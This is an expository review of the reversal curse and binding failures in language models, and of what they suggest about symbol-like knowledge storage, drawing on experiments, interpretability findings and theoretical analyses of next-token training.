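# The reversal curse and binding failures as evidence about symbol-like knowledge storage in language models

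## What it would mean for a network to store facts as symbols

A language model shows the reversal curse when it is trained on a fact in one order ("A is B") but fails to produce A when given B. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a model that is trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" and then fails badly at completing "Mary Stone's husband is". Binding failures happen within a single prompt. When the prompt lists many people and what each of them likes, or grows very long, the model begins to pair people with the wrong things. Both failures bear on a question older than language models, which is whether a neural network stores facts as symbols or in some looser way that resembles symbols in easy cases.

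A company database stores facts as symbols. Each employee has one identifier, which is used in the payroll, the holiday rota and the list of managers. You can look up an employee's manager or a manager's employees, and adding new rows doesn't change the existing ones. Symbol-like storage in a network would share these properties. One reusable item would stand for an entity in every role, and rules would apply to it whatever its content. The network would not need to contain anything that looks like a database row. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) cite the brain as evidence that it is enough to behave like a symbol manipulator.

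### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and each part adds its result to the vector. After three layers the vector at one token position is

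h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

where h₀ is the starting vector, the a's come from attention and the m's from the MLPs. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers exchange information through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

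Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" and a "value" vector at every position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head copies. In the models discussed here, heads copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones. As Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) explain in *Mixing Mechanisms*, no information about tea can reach the position of "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", because "tea" comes afterwards. This restriction fits next-token prediction, which trains a model to predict each token from only the tokens before it.

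MLP layers work on one position at a time. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. So when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", attention combines information from the words of the name, and MLP layers probably supply much of what the model has learned about the tower. There are many exceptions to this pattern.

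Directions in the space of possible activations (the vectors a model produces as it runs) often carry meaning, whereas individual numbers in the residual stream rarely do by themselves. Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the activation onto the feature's direction, and they strengthen the feature by adding more of that direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts this way. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which says that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weaker one that covers only some concepts. Experiments support the weaker version, but the strong one has well-documented counterexamples. Models also seem to represent more features than the space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other and overlap slightly.

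### Two places to hold a fact

A model can have access to a fact in two ways. Training may have stored it in the weights, the fixed numbers that determine what each layer computes. Or the fact may be in the prompt, in which case the model holds it only in the activations it computes from that text. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that knowledge in the weights can conflict with the prompt, and that models then often ignore the prompt.

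Knowledge from the prompt and knowledge from training are also stored in different places. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) locates prompt knowledge in the key and value vectors that a transformer keeps for later tokens to use. The weights don't change, and the knowledge lasts as long as the prompt does. Knowledge in the weights persists across prompts, but the model has to regenerate it each time from a cue, and the result depends on the cue. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) counts this dependence among the drawbacks of writing facts into weights, noting that the knowledge can be directional, so that "A is B" does not yield "B is A", and that a model reliably extracts a fact only if training showed it in diverse forms.

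*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) compares how models generalise from the same controlled sets of facts when these are in the prompt and when they are put into the weights by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small dataset). Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt. Exceptions included some cases where fine-tuned models managed reversals that were embedded in a larger structure of knowledge. A model's failure with knowledge in its weights is therefore poor evidence about how it handles knowledge in a prompt, and vice versa.

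### Variables, bindings and directions

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". Each clause contains one entity group, Pete with jam in the first and Ann with pie in the second. To answer "Who loves pie?", a model needs a binding, which is something that ties Ann to pie. A record that Pete, Ann, jam and pie all occurred would not be enough.

A variable, in algebra or in a computer program, can hold different values while the rules that use it stay the same. The rule "add one to x" works whether x is 5 or 500. Answering a question such as "Who loves pie?" calls for something similar. The model has to find the clause that mentions the food and return the person in it, and the same procedure should work whether the person is Ann or someone whose name never appeared in training.

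A direction in the residual stream could serve as a variable. Suppose that one direction, at each entity's position, carries a label for the clause the entity belongs to. The direction is the variable, and how far the activation lies along it is the value. Pete and jam get one value, and Ann and pie get another. A later layer that picks out this direction can match entities by label, regardless of who or what they are. Researchers have found vectors of roughly this sort, called binding IDs.

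Being able to read the right answer off a direction in a model's activations is weak evidence that the model uses that direction. The usual check is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on two inputs, replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and see whether the output changes as predicted. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. In a related method, steering, researchers push the activations along a direction and look for a change in behaviour. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, warn that successful steering does not show that the unedited model relies on that direction.

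Their own experiment distinguishes a direction from the value along it. They varied how authoritative a claim in the prompt was said to be, kept its content fixed, and looked for directions that tracked the authority. They then took pairs of prompts that contradicted what the model had learned in training and exchanged only the values along those directions between a high-authority and a low-authority version. The exchange reproduced 30–68% of the shift in which source the model followed, while matched controls reproduced almost none. In this respect the directions behave like variables. But a direction learned on a different task closed only 9% of the gap, against 57% for one learned on the task under test, even though both interventions exchanged values from the task under test. A programmer would expect a variable to keep the same address across tasks. A direction can therefore act as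 a variable within one task without being a general one, although this finding concerns the choice between prompt and memory, and bindings between entities may transfer better between tasks.

### The binding problem

Neuroscientists knew of this difficulty long before language models existed. The brain seems to process colour, shape and movement separately, yet people see a single object, such as a red apple. The binding problem is the question of how the brain combines these features. Greff and colleagues also use the term for an artificial network's inability to flexibly and dynamically combine information distributed across the network.

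Greff and colleagues give the example of a network with one set of features for colour and another for shape. A red apple and a green pear together activate the features for red, green, apple and pear. A green apple and a red pear activate the same four, so the active features don't show which colour belongs to which shape. This ambiguity is known as the superposition catastrophe, and Frank Rosenblatt had pointed out a simple form of it by 1961. Giving each object its own features would keep the objects separate, but they would no longer share a common format, and the network could not compare them. A good scheme needs both separation and a common format, and Greff and colleagues argue that a plain network of MLP layers struggles to provide both.

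Transformers start from a better position, since each token has its own vector and Pete need not share one with Ann. Other ways out exist on paper. Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation, from 1990, binds two vectors by multiplying them into a matrix (their outer product) and stores several bindings by adding the matrices. Applied to the example, with each name standing for a vector:

T = Pete·jamᵀ + Ann·pieᵀ

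If the two food vectors have length one and lie at right angles, multiplying T by the vector for pie cancels the first term and returns Ann. If the same is true of the two people, multiplying the transposed matrix by Ann returns pie. The matrix contains no list of symbols, yet the relation can be queried from either end and for any person or food. However, a 100-dimensional space has room for only 100 vectors at right angles to one another, and past that point each query returns the right answer mixed with parts of others. Storage in vectors can therefore support symbol-like behaviour in principle, but how far a trained transformer achieves this has to be tested by experiment.

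Greff and colleagues were pessimistic about that. They aligned themselves with Jerry Fodor, Zenon Pylyshyn and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and attributed the poor generalisation of neural networks to a lack of symbol-like entities. However, they wrote in 2020, and much of their evidence came from image classifiers and game-playing agents.

### Four tests

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the classic account of what symbols make possible, while attacking the idea that networks of simple units could explain thought. Their main argument rests on systematicity: anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". This is expected if both thoughts are built from the same parts by the same rules, but unexplained if each thought is a separate unit in a network. They allowed that a network could be built to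 implement a symbol system, but objected that nothing in the network approach required it to. Four working tests for a language model follow from this line of thought, some more directly than others.

**In the role test, one item must stand for an entity in every role.** Fodor and Pylyshyn consider a scheme that represents John's loving the girl with the features "John-agent", "loves" and "the-girl-patient". If these features are atomic, "John-agent" is no more related to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle", and the system can infer nothing about one from what it learns about the other. The reversal curse is relevant to this test because a model trained on "A is B" may represent an entity differently as the source, A, than as the target, B. Wang and Sun conjecture that this difference is one of two main causes of the curse, so they class the curse as a binding problem, in which the model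 fails to bind two appearances of the same entity.

The **two-way test** checks whether a network can use a relation from either end. A fact can be written as (e₁, r, e₂), such as (Tom Smith, wife, Mary Stone). The same information in reverse is (e₂, r⁻¹, e₁), or (Mary Stone, husband, Tom Smith). If training makes "Mary Stone" a likely answer to "Who is Tom Smith's wife?", then "Tom Smith" should become a likely answer to "Who is Mary Stone's husband?" The reversal curse is a direct failure of this test for knowledge in the weights.

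The reversal curse is only loosely related to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Their argument concerns which thoughts a mind can have at all, and "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John" are different thoughts, either of which can be true without the other. The reversal curse concerns recovering the same fact from its other end. A model with the curse can still process the sentence "Mary Stone's husband is Tom Smith" if it is given that sentence. Failing the reversal test also does not prove by itself that the storage is unlike symbols. A printed telephone directory consists entirely of symbols, yet it is nearly useless for finding a name from a number. The role test is more fundamental, so it is important to find out whether a reversal failure comes from split representations or only from a one-way lookup.

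In the **crowding test**, a binding must hold whatever other items are present. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe someone who believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. If this belief is stored only as a set of features (John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient), it is indistinguishable from the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Adding a feature for each combination would distinguish them, but the number of features needed soon approaches the number of sentences in the language. Binding failures in prompts with many entities are relevant to this test. Some decline in accuracy need not count against a model, since Greff and colleagues put human working memory at around three to nine objects. The pattern of the errors, and whether they depend on which other items are nearby, is more telling.

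**The length test is whether the scheme works at lengths not seen in training.** A rule for taking "P" from "P and Q" should also work on "P and Q and R". Fodor and Pylyshyn mock the idea of a mind that can simplify statements with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six. But they set aside the argument from the unlimited productivity of thought, because their opponents could reject the premise, and they accept in a footnote that a mind might manage a short inference and fail at a long one of the same logical type. A gradual decline with length is therefore weaker evidence against symbols than an abrupt break just past the longest training example. Failures on long prompts bear on this test only when the prompts are longer than those the model saw in training. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that thousands of tokens of filler between the entity groups blur part of the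 binding signal, but filler can do that well within the lengths seen in training.

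## What models do when asked a learned fact in reverse

The two-way test is the easiest of the four to run. Researchers teach a model a fact in one order, ask for it in the other, and count the right answers. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran three such experiments on the models of the time and named the failure.

Not every sentence of the form "A is B" has a valid reverse. For example, "Snow is white" doesn't imply "White is snow". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping A and B may therefore test for something a model should not do. Berglund and colleagues avoided the problem by using descriptions that each fit only one person, so a statement such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" is still true when reversed.

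### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues needed facts that no model had been trained on for their first experiment, so they had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions. Thirty facts put the name first, and another thirty put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A further thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the models a chance to learn that such facts come in both orders. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order, making 900 short documents for each one-way group. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, and tested them with ten new phrasings of each one-way fact.

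When the question followed the trained order, the largest model produced the exact description 50.0% of the time and the exact name 96.7% of the time. Names scored higher partly because they are easier to match word for word than descriptions. In the reverse direction, the scores were 0.0% and 0.1%. Picking one of a group's thirty names at random would have been right about 3% of the time.

A model can score zero and still have learned something. Training might have raised the right name's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the model would still almost never answer with it. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues took the facts trained with the name first, gave the models the descriptions, and compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. Across twelve training runs, three at each model size, neither of their two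 statistical tests found a significant difference in any run. In eleven of the twelve, the right name was on average slightly less likely than the random one.

The failure persisted when Berglund and colleagues tried twenty combinations of training settings on the smallest GPT-3 model, repeated the test on Meta's open model Llama-7b, and built a larger dataset of 40,000 documents. On that dataset, the smallest GPT-3 scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. The result may not hold outside this setting, since fine-tuning on a few thousand synthetic sentences is not how a model learns most of what it knows.

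### Real parents and reversed instructions

The second experiment tested facts that models had learned in ordinary training. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each of these parents, allowing ten attempts and counting one correct answer as a success. GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time. (A note to one of the paper's charts gives 28%.) For example, GPT-4 could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for her son.

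This is the best-known example of the reversal curse, but it is weaker evidence than the first experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4's training data contained or in which order it stated each fact. An obscure name such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's may also be a poor cue whatever order the training data used. The experiment used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction, so some drop in the reverse direction was likely. Finally, OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues checked this last possibility with Llama-1 models that had no such training, and found the same gap between parents and children. The other objections stand, and the researchers call their conclusions from this experiment tentative.

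In the third experiment the facts were instructions. One version of the training data worded them as "Answer *question* with *answer*", and the other as "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". Each version had 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them the training data also included the question followed by its answer, to help the models connect the instruction with the behaviour, and the other 100 were for testing. Llama-1 models of three sizes scored above 80% when the instruction had put the question first, and below 7% when it had put the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attribute even those few correct answers to chance, since a trained answer can happen to suit a related question. Unlike in the test with celebrity facts, both groups of models received a question and had to produce an answer, so the gap cannot come from one kind of answer being easier to produce than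 another.

### Evidence from pre-training

Two other groups found the same effect at about the same time, and neither relied on fine-tuning a finished model on new facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and the name always came first. They also trained the models to answer the reverse question, "who is the person with these attributes?", for half of the people, then tested them on the other half.

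Accuracy was near zero, even on the easiest version of the question, which supplied all six attributes and asked only for a first name. It stayed near zero when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of every sentence, and also with larger models and five million people. Accuracy improved only when some attributes came before the name in the training text, in which case the question no longer reverses the trained order.

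Language models learn to predict what people write, so, as Berglund and colleagues concede, a model might have inferred "B is A" and still not produce it when prompted. This explanation is less plausible for models that were trained on thousands of reverse questions with correct answers. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models cannot serve as databases.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on Jane Austen's novels. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. Few people could do either, so they added a task that asked for a missing character in four-character Chinese idioms. They estimate that someone with a middle-school education in China would get the first character from the other three more than 80% of the time, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had great difficulty. As with the test on celebrities' parents,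 the models' training data is unknown, and Allen-Zhu and Li offer these results only as illustrations.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, came at the question from the training data. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one more sequence were added to its training set, without retraining the model. For a sequence z and a quantity f, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, the estimate is

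influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and L for its prediction error. The last term, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which training on z would push the weights. H describes how the total error curves around the current weights, and its inverse turns that push into the change at which the weights would settle. The first term measures how much this change would raise f. For large models H is far too big to compute, and Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that let them study models of up to 52 billion weights.

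They noticed the order effect in real training text. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the sequences that most increased the probability of "George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name. They then wrote test sequences about an invented country whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Reworded sequences stayed influential as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and what remained did not change when they deleted the words about the presidency. The reversed sentence made the string "Zorald Pfaff" more likely in general, without linking it to the presidency. This agrees with the log-probabilities in the first experiment of Berglund and colleagues.

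The effect extends to translation. For an English-to-Mandarin prompt, one training sequence of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116. Swapping the two languages in the sequence reduced its influence to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for a sequence containing only the Mandarin.

Grosse and colleagues suggest a cause that bears on the role test. A model processes the words in its input from the lower layers upwards, but forms its detailed predictions in the upper layers. A name in the input and a name the model is about to produce would then depend on different weights, and updating one set of weights would not directly update the other.

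Influence functions describe small changes around the final weights, so they could miss generalisation across word orders that emerges gradually during training, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates the method on small models, adds that training examples interact considerably and that the relevant property is hard to isolate, particularly for facts. Comparing word orders is less exposed to this problem than most uses of the method, because the two sequences have the same content and differ only in arrangement.

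### Reversing a fact in the prompt

Models do far better in reverse when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues repeated their first experiment on GPT-3 without any fine-tuning. They showed the model three solved examples, stated a fact about an invented celebrity in one order, and asked for it in the other. Three of the four model sizes scored 100% in both directions, and the smallest scored 100% in one and 96.67% in the other. After fine-tuning on the same kind of facts, every size of GPT-3 had scored near zero in reverse.

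The reversal curse comes from how training stores a fact in the weights, which seems to be closer to a one-way lookup from source to target. Models can still infer "B is A" from "A is B" in a prompt, and even one with 350 million weights could do so when both names were present. Lampinen and Chaudhry's comparison of prompts with fine-tuning supports the same conclusion.

Models' success with facts in the prompt is enough to pass the two-way test for that knowledge, but it is little evidence about the crowding test, because the prompt held only a handful of facts. The answer was also only a few words back, where attention could copy it.

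A model can also use the prompt to work around a fact stored in only one direction in its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could often name the Bible verse before a given one if it wrote out its steps. It recalled the number of the given verse, subtracted one, and recalled the verse with the new number. The training text supported both recalls, because Bibles and commentaries print verse numbers both before and after the text, so Allen-Zhu and Li do not count this as true inverse search.

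### Knowing and recalling

A multiple-choice question falls between these two cases, because the fact is in the weights but the prompt lists the possible answers. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, used such questions to test whether models lack the reversed fact or only fail to recall it. They fine-tuned six chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on facts about the celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues. They asked about each fact in both directions, as an open question and with four options. The table gives the range of scores across the six models, in per cent. The open-question scores measure the share of the right words that appeared in the answer. Guessing among the four options would score 25%.

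| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | Description | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | Description | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |
| Description first | Name | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |

In the second row, models that almost never produced the name from the description could usually pick it out of four options. The weights therefore stored a link between the name and the description, and the models could use it to answer a reversed question. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand that A and B are the same person, and they describe the curse as a problem of backward recall.

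When the prompt contains four names, a model could answer by looking up each one in the trained direction and checking which description fits. A person with a printed telephone directory can find the owner of a number the same way if there are only four candidates. Success with options therefore shows that the fact is stored and accessible, which the open questions left in doubt, but not that the model can use the relation in both directions.

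In the third row, the models correctly answered who composed "Abyssal Melodies" when asked directly, but did no better than guessing when the right name was one of four options. Two models with 70 billion weights showed the same pattern. Lin and colleagues attribute it to a "thinking bias", in which recall tends to start from names. On this account, a model given the four options starts from each name and fails to recall the matching description, because the training text put the description before the name.

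They support this in two ways. First, they told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. When the question gave a description and the options were names, the written fact still began with a name in 70–97% of cases, depending on the model and the training order. The figure was 91–98% for models with no extra training that were asked about real celebrities. One model that had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, and chose him. Second, they estimated how much each word mattered to the answer by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the error with respect to that weight. In the middle and later layers, names mattered more than descriptions, wherever they appeared in the question.

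Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. The attention scores are only correlational, since no intervention such as activation patching tested them. The written steps also don't simply reproduce what a model does without them. When facts were name-first and the question gave the description, writing out a fact lowered the four models' accuracy from 65–72% to 33–60%. When facts were description-first, it raised accuracy from about 25–29% to 28–48%, so the models could sometimes recall a fact from its description. These results fit a preference for names better than a fixed rule.

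Lin and colleagues found this pattern with invented novels as well as people. Models could use a fact about a novel in multiple-choice questions only if the title had come before the plot in training. Extending training from 3 to 20 rounds did not help. Practice questions about other invented celebrities improved only the answers about those celebrities.

Lin and colleagues also tried a training method that lets a model use text on both sides of a gap. For name-first facts, it largely removed the reversal curse on open questions, raising two models' accuracy from 0.3% and 2.2% to 92.1% and 87.9%. For description-first facts, the same models still scored only 25–33% on four-option multiple-choice questions. A model can therefore learn to recall some facts in reverse and still fail to use others it has learned. Lin and colleagues did not establish why models prefer names, but they suggest that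 the preference may reflect how people usually order information in training text.

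## Why next-token training stores a fact in one direction

A one-way lookup would explain these results, but most of them come only from models' answers to questions. Researchers have also studied what happens inside models as they recall a fact, and have analyzed mathematically how next-token training changes the weights.

### From a name to an answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion) complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". For about 1,200 sentences that each model completed correctly, they blocked parts of the computation to see which parts the answer depended on.

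Recall begins at the last token of the source's name, here "Music", because it is the first position with access to the whole name. Early MLP layers add information about the source to the vector there. Geva and colleagues used this vector to score words, and the top-scoring words for "Iron Man" in GPT-2 included "Marvel" and "Stark". When they switched off ten consecutive early MLP layers at this position, the share of top-scoring words related to the source fell by about 88%. Switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

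Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves separately to the last position in the sentence, where the model predicts the next token. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to pick one attribute out of the source's vector. Geva and colleagues found this step in 68.2% of GPT-2's sentences. In those sentences, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the source's vector, and attention moved it to first place. The model then turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Apple" scores highest.

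Later work by Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that the earliest attention layers mattered more in models based on Qwen. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) call the idea that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They looked for the smallest set of layers that a source's vector must pass through before the model can give the answer. In two models with 8 billion weights, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. In about 80% of cases a second set of layers was also enough, although the models may not use it in normal operation.

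The reversal curse depends less on where a fact is stored than on the direction of the computation. In all of these accounts, the network takes the source's name as input and produces the target as output.

### A separate entry for each direction

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed in September 2023 that a model stores "A is B" as an entry in a one-way lookup table. Going from B to A would need a separate entry, which training on "A is B" doesn't create.

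Take Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. In Nanda's sketch, an early attention head copies "Tom" to the position of "Cruise". A neuron in an MLP layer responds to that combination and writes "Mary" as the next output, with "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" marked for the two positions after it. Late attention heads pass these on when their turn comes. The neuron adds

v · σ(w · h)

to the residual stream, where h is the vector at the current position, w holds the neuron's input weights, v holds its output weights, and σ is a function that stays near zero unless w matches h. To store this fact, w has to match "Tom Cruise" as the name appears in early layers, and v has to point towards "Mary" as an output. The reverse fact needs input weights that match "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and output weights that point towards "Tom". A neuron with the first pair of weights contributes nothing to the second task.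 Grosse and colleagues suggested the same split between reading a name and producing it.

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a construction of an MLP layer that can supply the source, relation or target of a fact when given the other two. The layer reserves three rows of weights for each pair of source and target. The construction proves that separate entries are enough for two-way recall, but not that they are necessary.

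Nanda offered his account as an intuition, not an experimental result. He also suggested that in this kind of lookup, a direction has a fixed meaning, such as "the previous token is Tom", and there is no variable that could hold any name. When the fact is in the prompt, a model can instead attend to whichever name is in the right place and copy it.

### A toy example

The claim about training is easy to check in a very small model. Suppose that the vocabulary has only four names, Tom, Mary, Ann and Pete, and that the model reads one name and predicts the next. Each name is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that name's own place and 0 everywhere else. The model has a single weight matrix W, and its score for the name y after the name x is

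score(y | x) = xᵀ W y = W[x, y]

so each score is just one entry of the matrix. The model turns scores into probabilities in the usual way:

p(y | x) = exp(W[x, y]) / Σᵥ exp(W[x, v])

Now train it on "Tom Mary". The loss is the negative log-probability of the right answer:

L = −log p(Mary | Tom) = −W[Tom, Mary] + log Σᵥ exp(W[Tom, v])

Only entries in Tom's row appear in this expression. The gradient is therefore

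∂L/∂W[Tom, Mary] = p(Mary | Tom) − 1

∂L/∂W[Tom, v] = p(v | Tom), for every other name v

∂L/∂W[u, v] = 0, for every u other than Tom

Training moves the weights against the gradient. If all the weights start at zero, every name has a probability of 1/4. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives this matrix, in which each row is the name the model reads and each column is the name it might predict:

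| | Tom | Mary | Ann | Pete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tom** | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **Mary** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ann** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Pete** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of Mary after Tom has risen from 25% to 48%, and more steps will bring it close to 100%. The probability of Tom after Mary is still 25%, and it will stay there however long the training lasts. The weight that would raise it, W[Mary, Tom], is in Mary's row, which changes only when the model reads "Mary" and predicts the next word. In ordinary text some word follows "Mary", so the row changes, but the update raises the probability of whichever word that is.

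*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* includes a similar two-token calculation. It adds that the reverse weight does change if the model is trained to fill in a hidden A from B.

### What Zhu and colleagues proved

Real models don't use one-hot vectors, and they see many facts in both orders. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proved that the asymmetry persists under some of these conditions.

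Their first model has the same form as the toy one, with a matrix Θ in place of W, but each token is a random vector with d numbers in it. Such vectors are nearly at right angles to each other when d is large. The training data consists of n pairs, such as authors and books. All but one of the pairs appear in both orders, and the test is whether the model can reverse the remaining one. One training step on x followed by y changes the two scores as follows, where η is the learning rate and ȳ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions:

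change in score(y | x) = η (x · x)((y − ȳ) · y)

change in score(x | y) = η (y · x)((y − ȳ) · x)

In the forward score, x · x is about 1. The reverse score has y · x instead, which for random vectors with 1,000 numbers is typically about 0.03 in magnitude and is as likely to be negative as positive. So forward training does change the reverse score slightly, but too little to be useful.

Zhu and colleagues turned this into a bound that holds throughout training. If L is the training loss and L_rev is the loss on the reversed pair, then with high probability

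L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

where ε can be as close to zero as one likes if d is large enough. With ε = 0.01, a training loss that has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value leaves the reverse loss at no less than 93% of its own. The proof needs an absurdly large d, more than a hundred trillion for ten pairs and a hundred tokens. However, Zhu and colleagues report that in experiments d only had to be on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

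The second model is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, "A → B" or "B ← A", where the arrows are tokens for a relation and its inverse. Each entity is a single token, and the relevant weights start at zero. Some pairs appear in training in both directions and others in only one. For every trained sentence, the probability of the right final token approaches 1. For the untrained direction of a one-way pair, it never rises above 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size, so the model does no better than a random guess.

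This result depends heavily on the simplifications. The model predicts the last token from the arrow's position, which in this set-up can attend only to the first entity and not to the arrow itself. The prediction therefore depends on that entity's row of weights. Because the arrow has no effect on the prediction, the model could never learn that "←" undoes "→", however many examples it saw. The theorem explains why storing a fact in a lookup table doesn't also store its reverse, but it can't explain why a more capable network fails to learn the rule.

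*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes some of the simplifications in Zhu and colleagues' model. In its one-layer model, the relation contributes to the score, and two matrices replace the single one that Zhu and colleagues used. After training on forward facts alone, the model still gives the right name the same score as every other candidate when the question is reversed. The tie breaks if the training data also maps each name to itself.

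Zhu and colleagues also trained a 24-layer transformer, which their theorem does not cover. The training data included 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one, and the model did no better than guessing on the untrained direction of those 60. When they gave the model a single entity, its score for the partner was high if that direction had been in the training data and close to zero if it had not, as the theory predicts. This is better evidence about the missing rule than the theorem is, because a deep transformer can make use of the arrow, though 140 examples may be too few to learn the rule from.

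The same argument also predicts that a model won't directly link facts it learned separately. Training on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" in separate sentences doesn't strengthen the weights from A to C. Zhu and colleagues proved this for the one-layer transformer too. To get from A to C, the model has to write out B as an intermediate step.

### Storing a relation so that both ends can use it

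One-way storage is not the only option for a network. A bilinear store has one matrix Mᵣ for each relation r, and scores any pair of a source s and a target o by

f(s, o) = sᵀ Mᵣ o

Like Smolensky's tensor products, this store can retrieve a fact from either its subject or its object. Because sᵀ Mᵣ o equals oᵀ Mᵣᵀ s, the transpose of Mᵣ represents the inverse relation.

Zhu and colleagues' first model is also bilinear, and it still has the reversal curse. The fact is in its matrix, but the model reads the matrix only along rows. In the toy example, a person could find Mary's husband by going down her column and picking the largest number, 0.75. To reverse a fact, the model would have to learn to use the transpose.

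*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that some transformers do learn this. The training data described 1,000 invented families of ten people each, linked by eight relations such as husband, mother and son. For half of the families, the data contained all 36 facts. For the other half, it left out who was whose father or mother, and the models were tested on those missing facts. A model could work them out from the facts it was given. For example, if A's husband is B and B's son is C, then C's father is B.

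Kim and colleagues trained 27 models from scratch, each with 206 million weights. They varied the weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step and so discourages memorising each fact separately. Every model learned the training facts perfectly, but all those with a weight decay below 1 failed the test. With higher values, some models scored almost 100% while others still failed.

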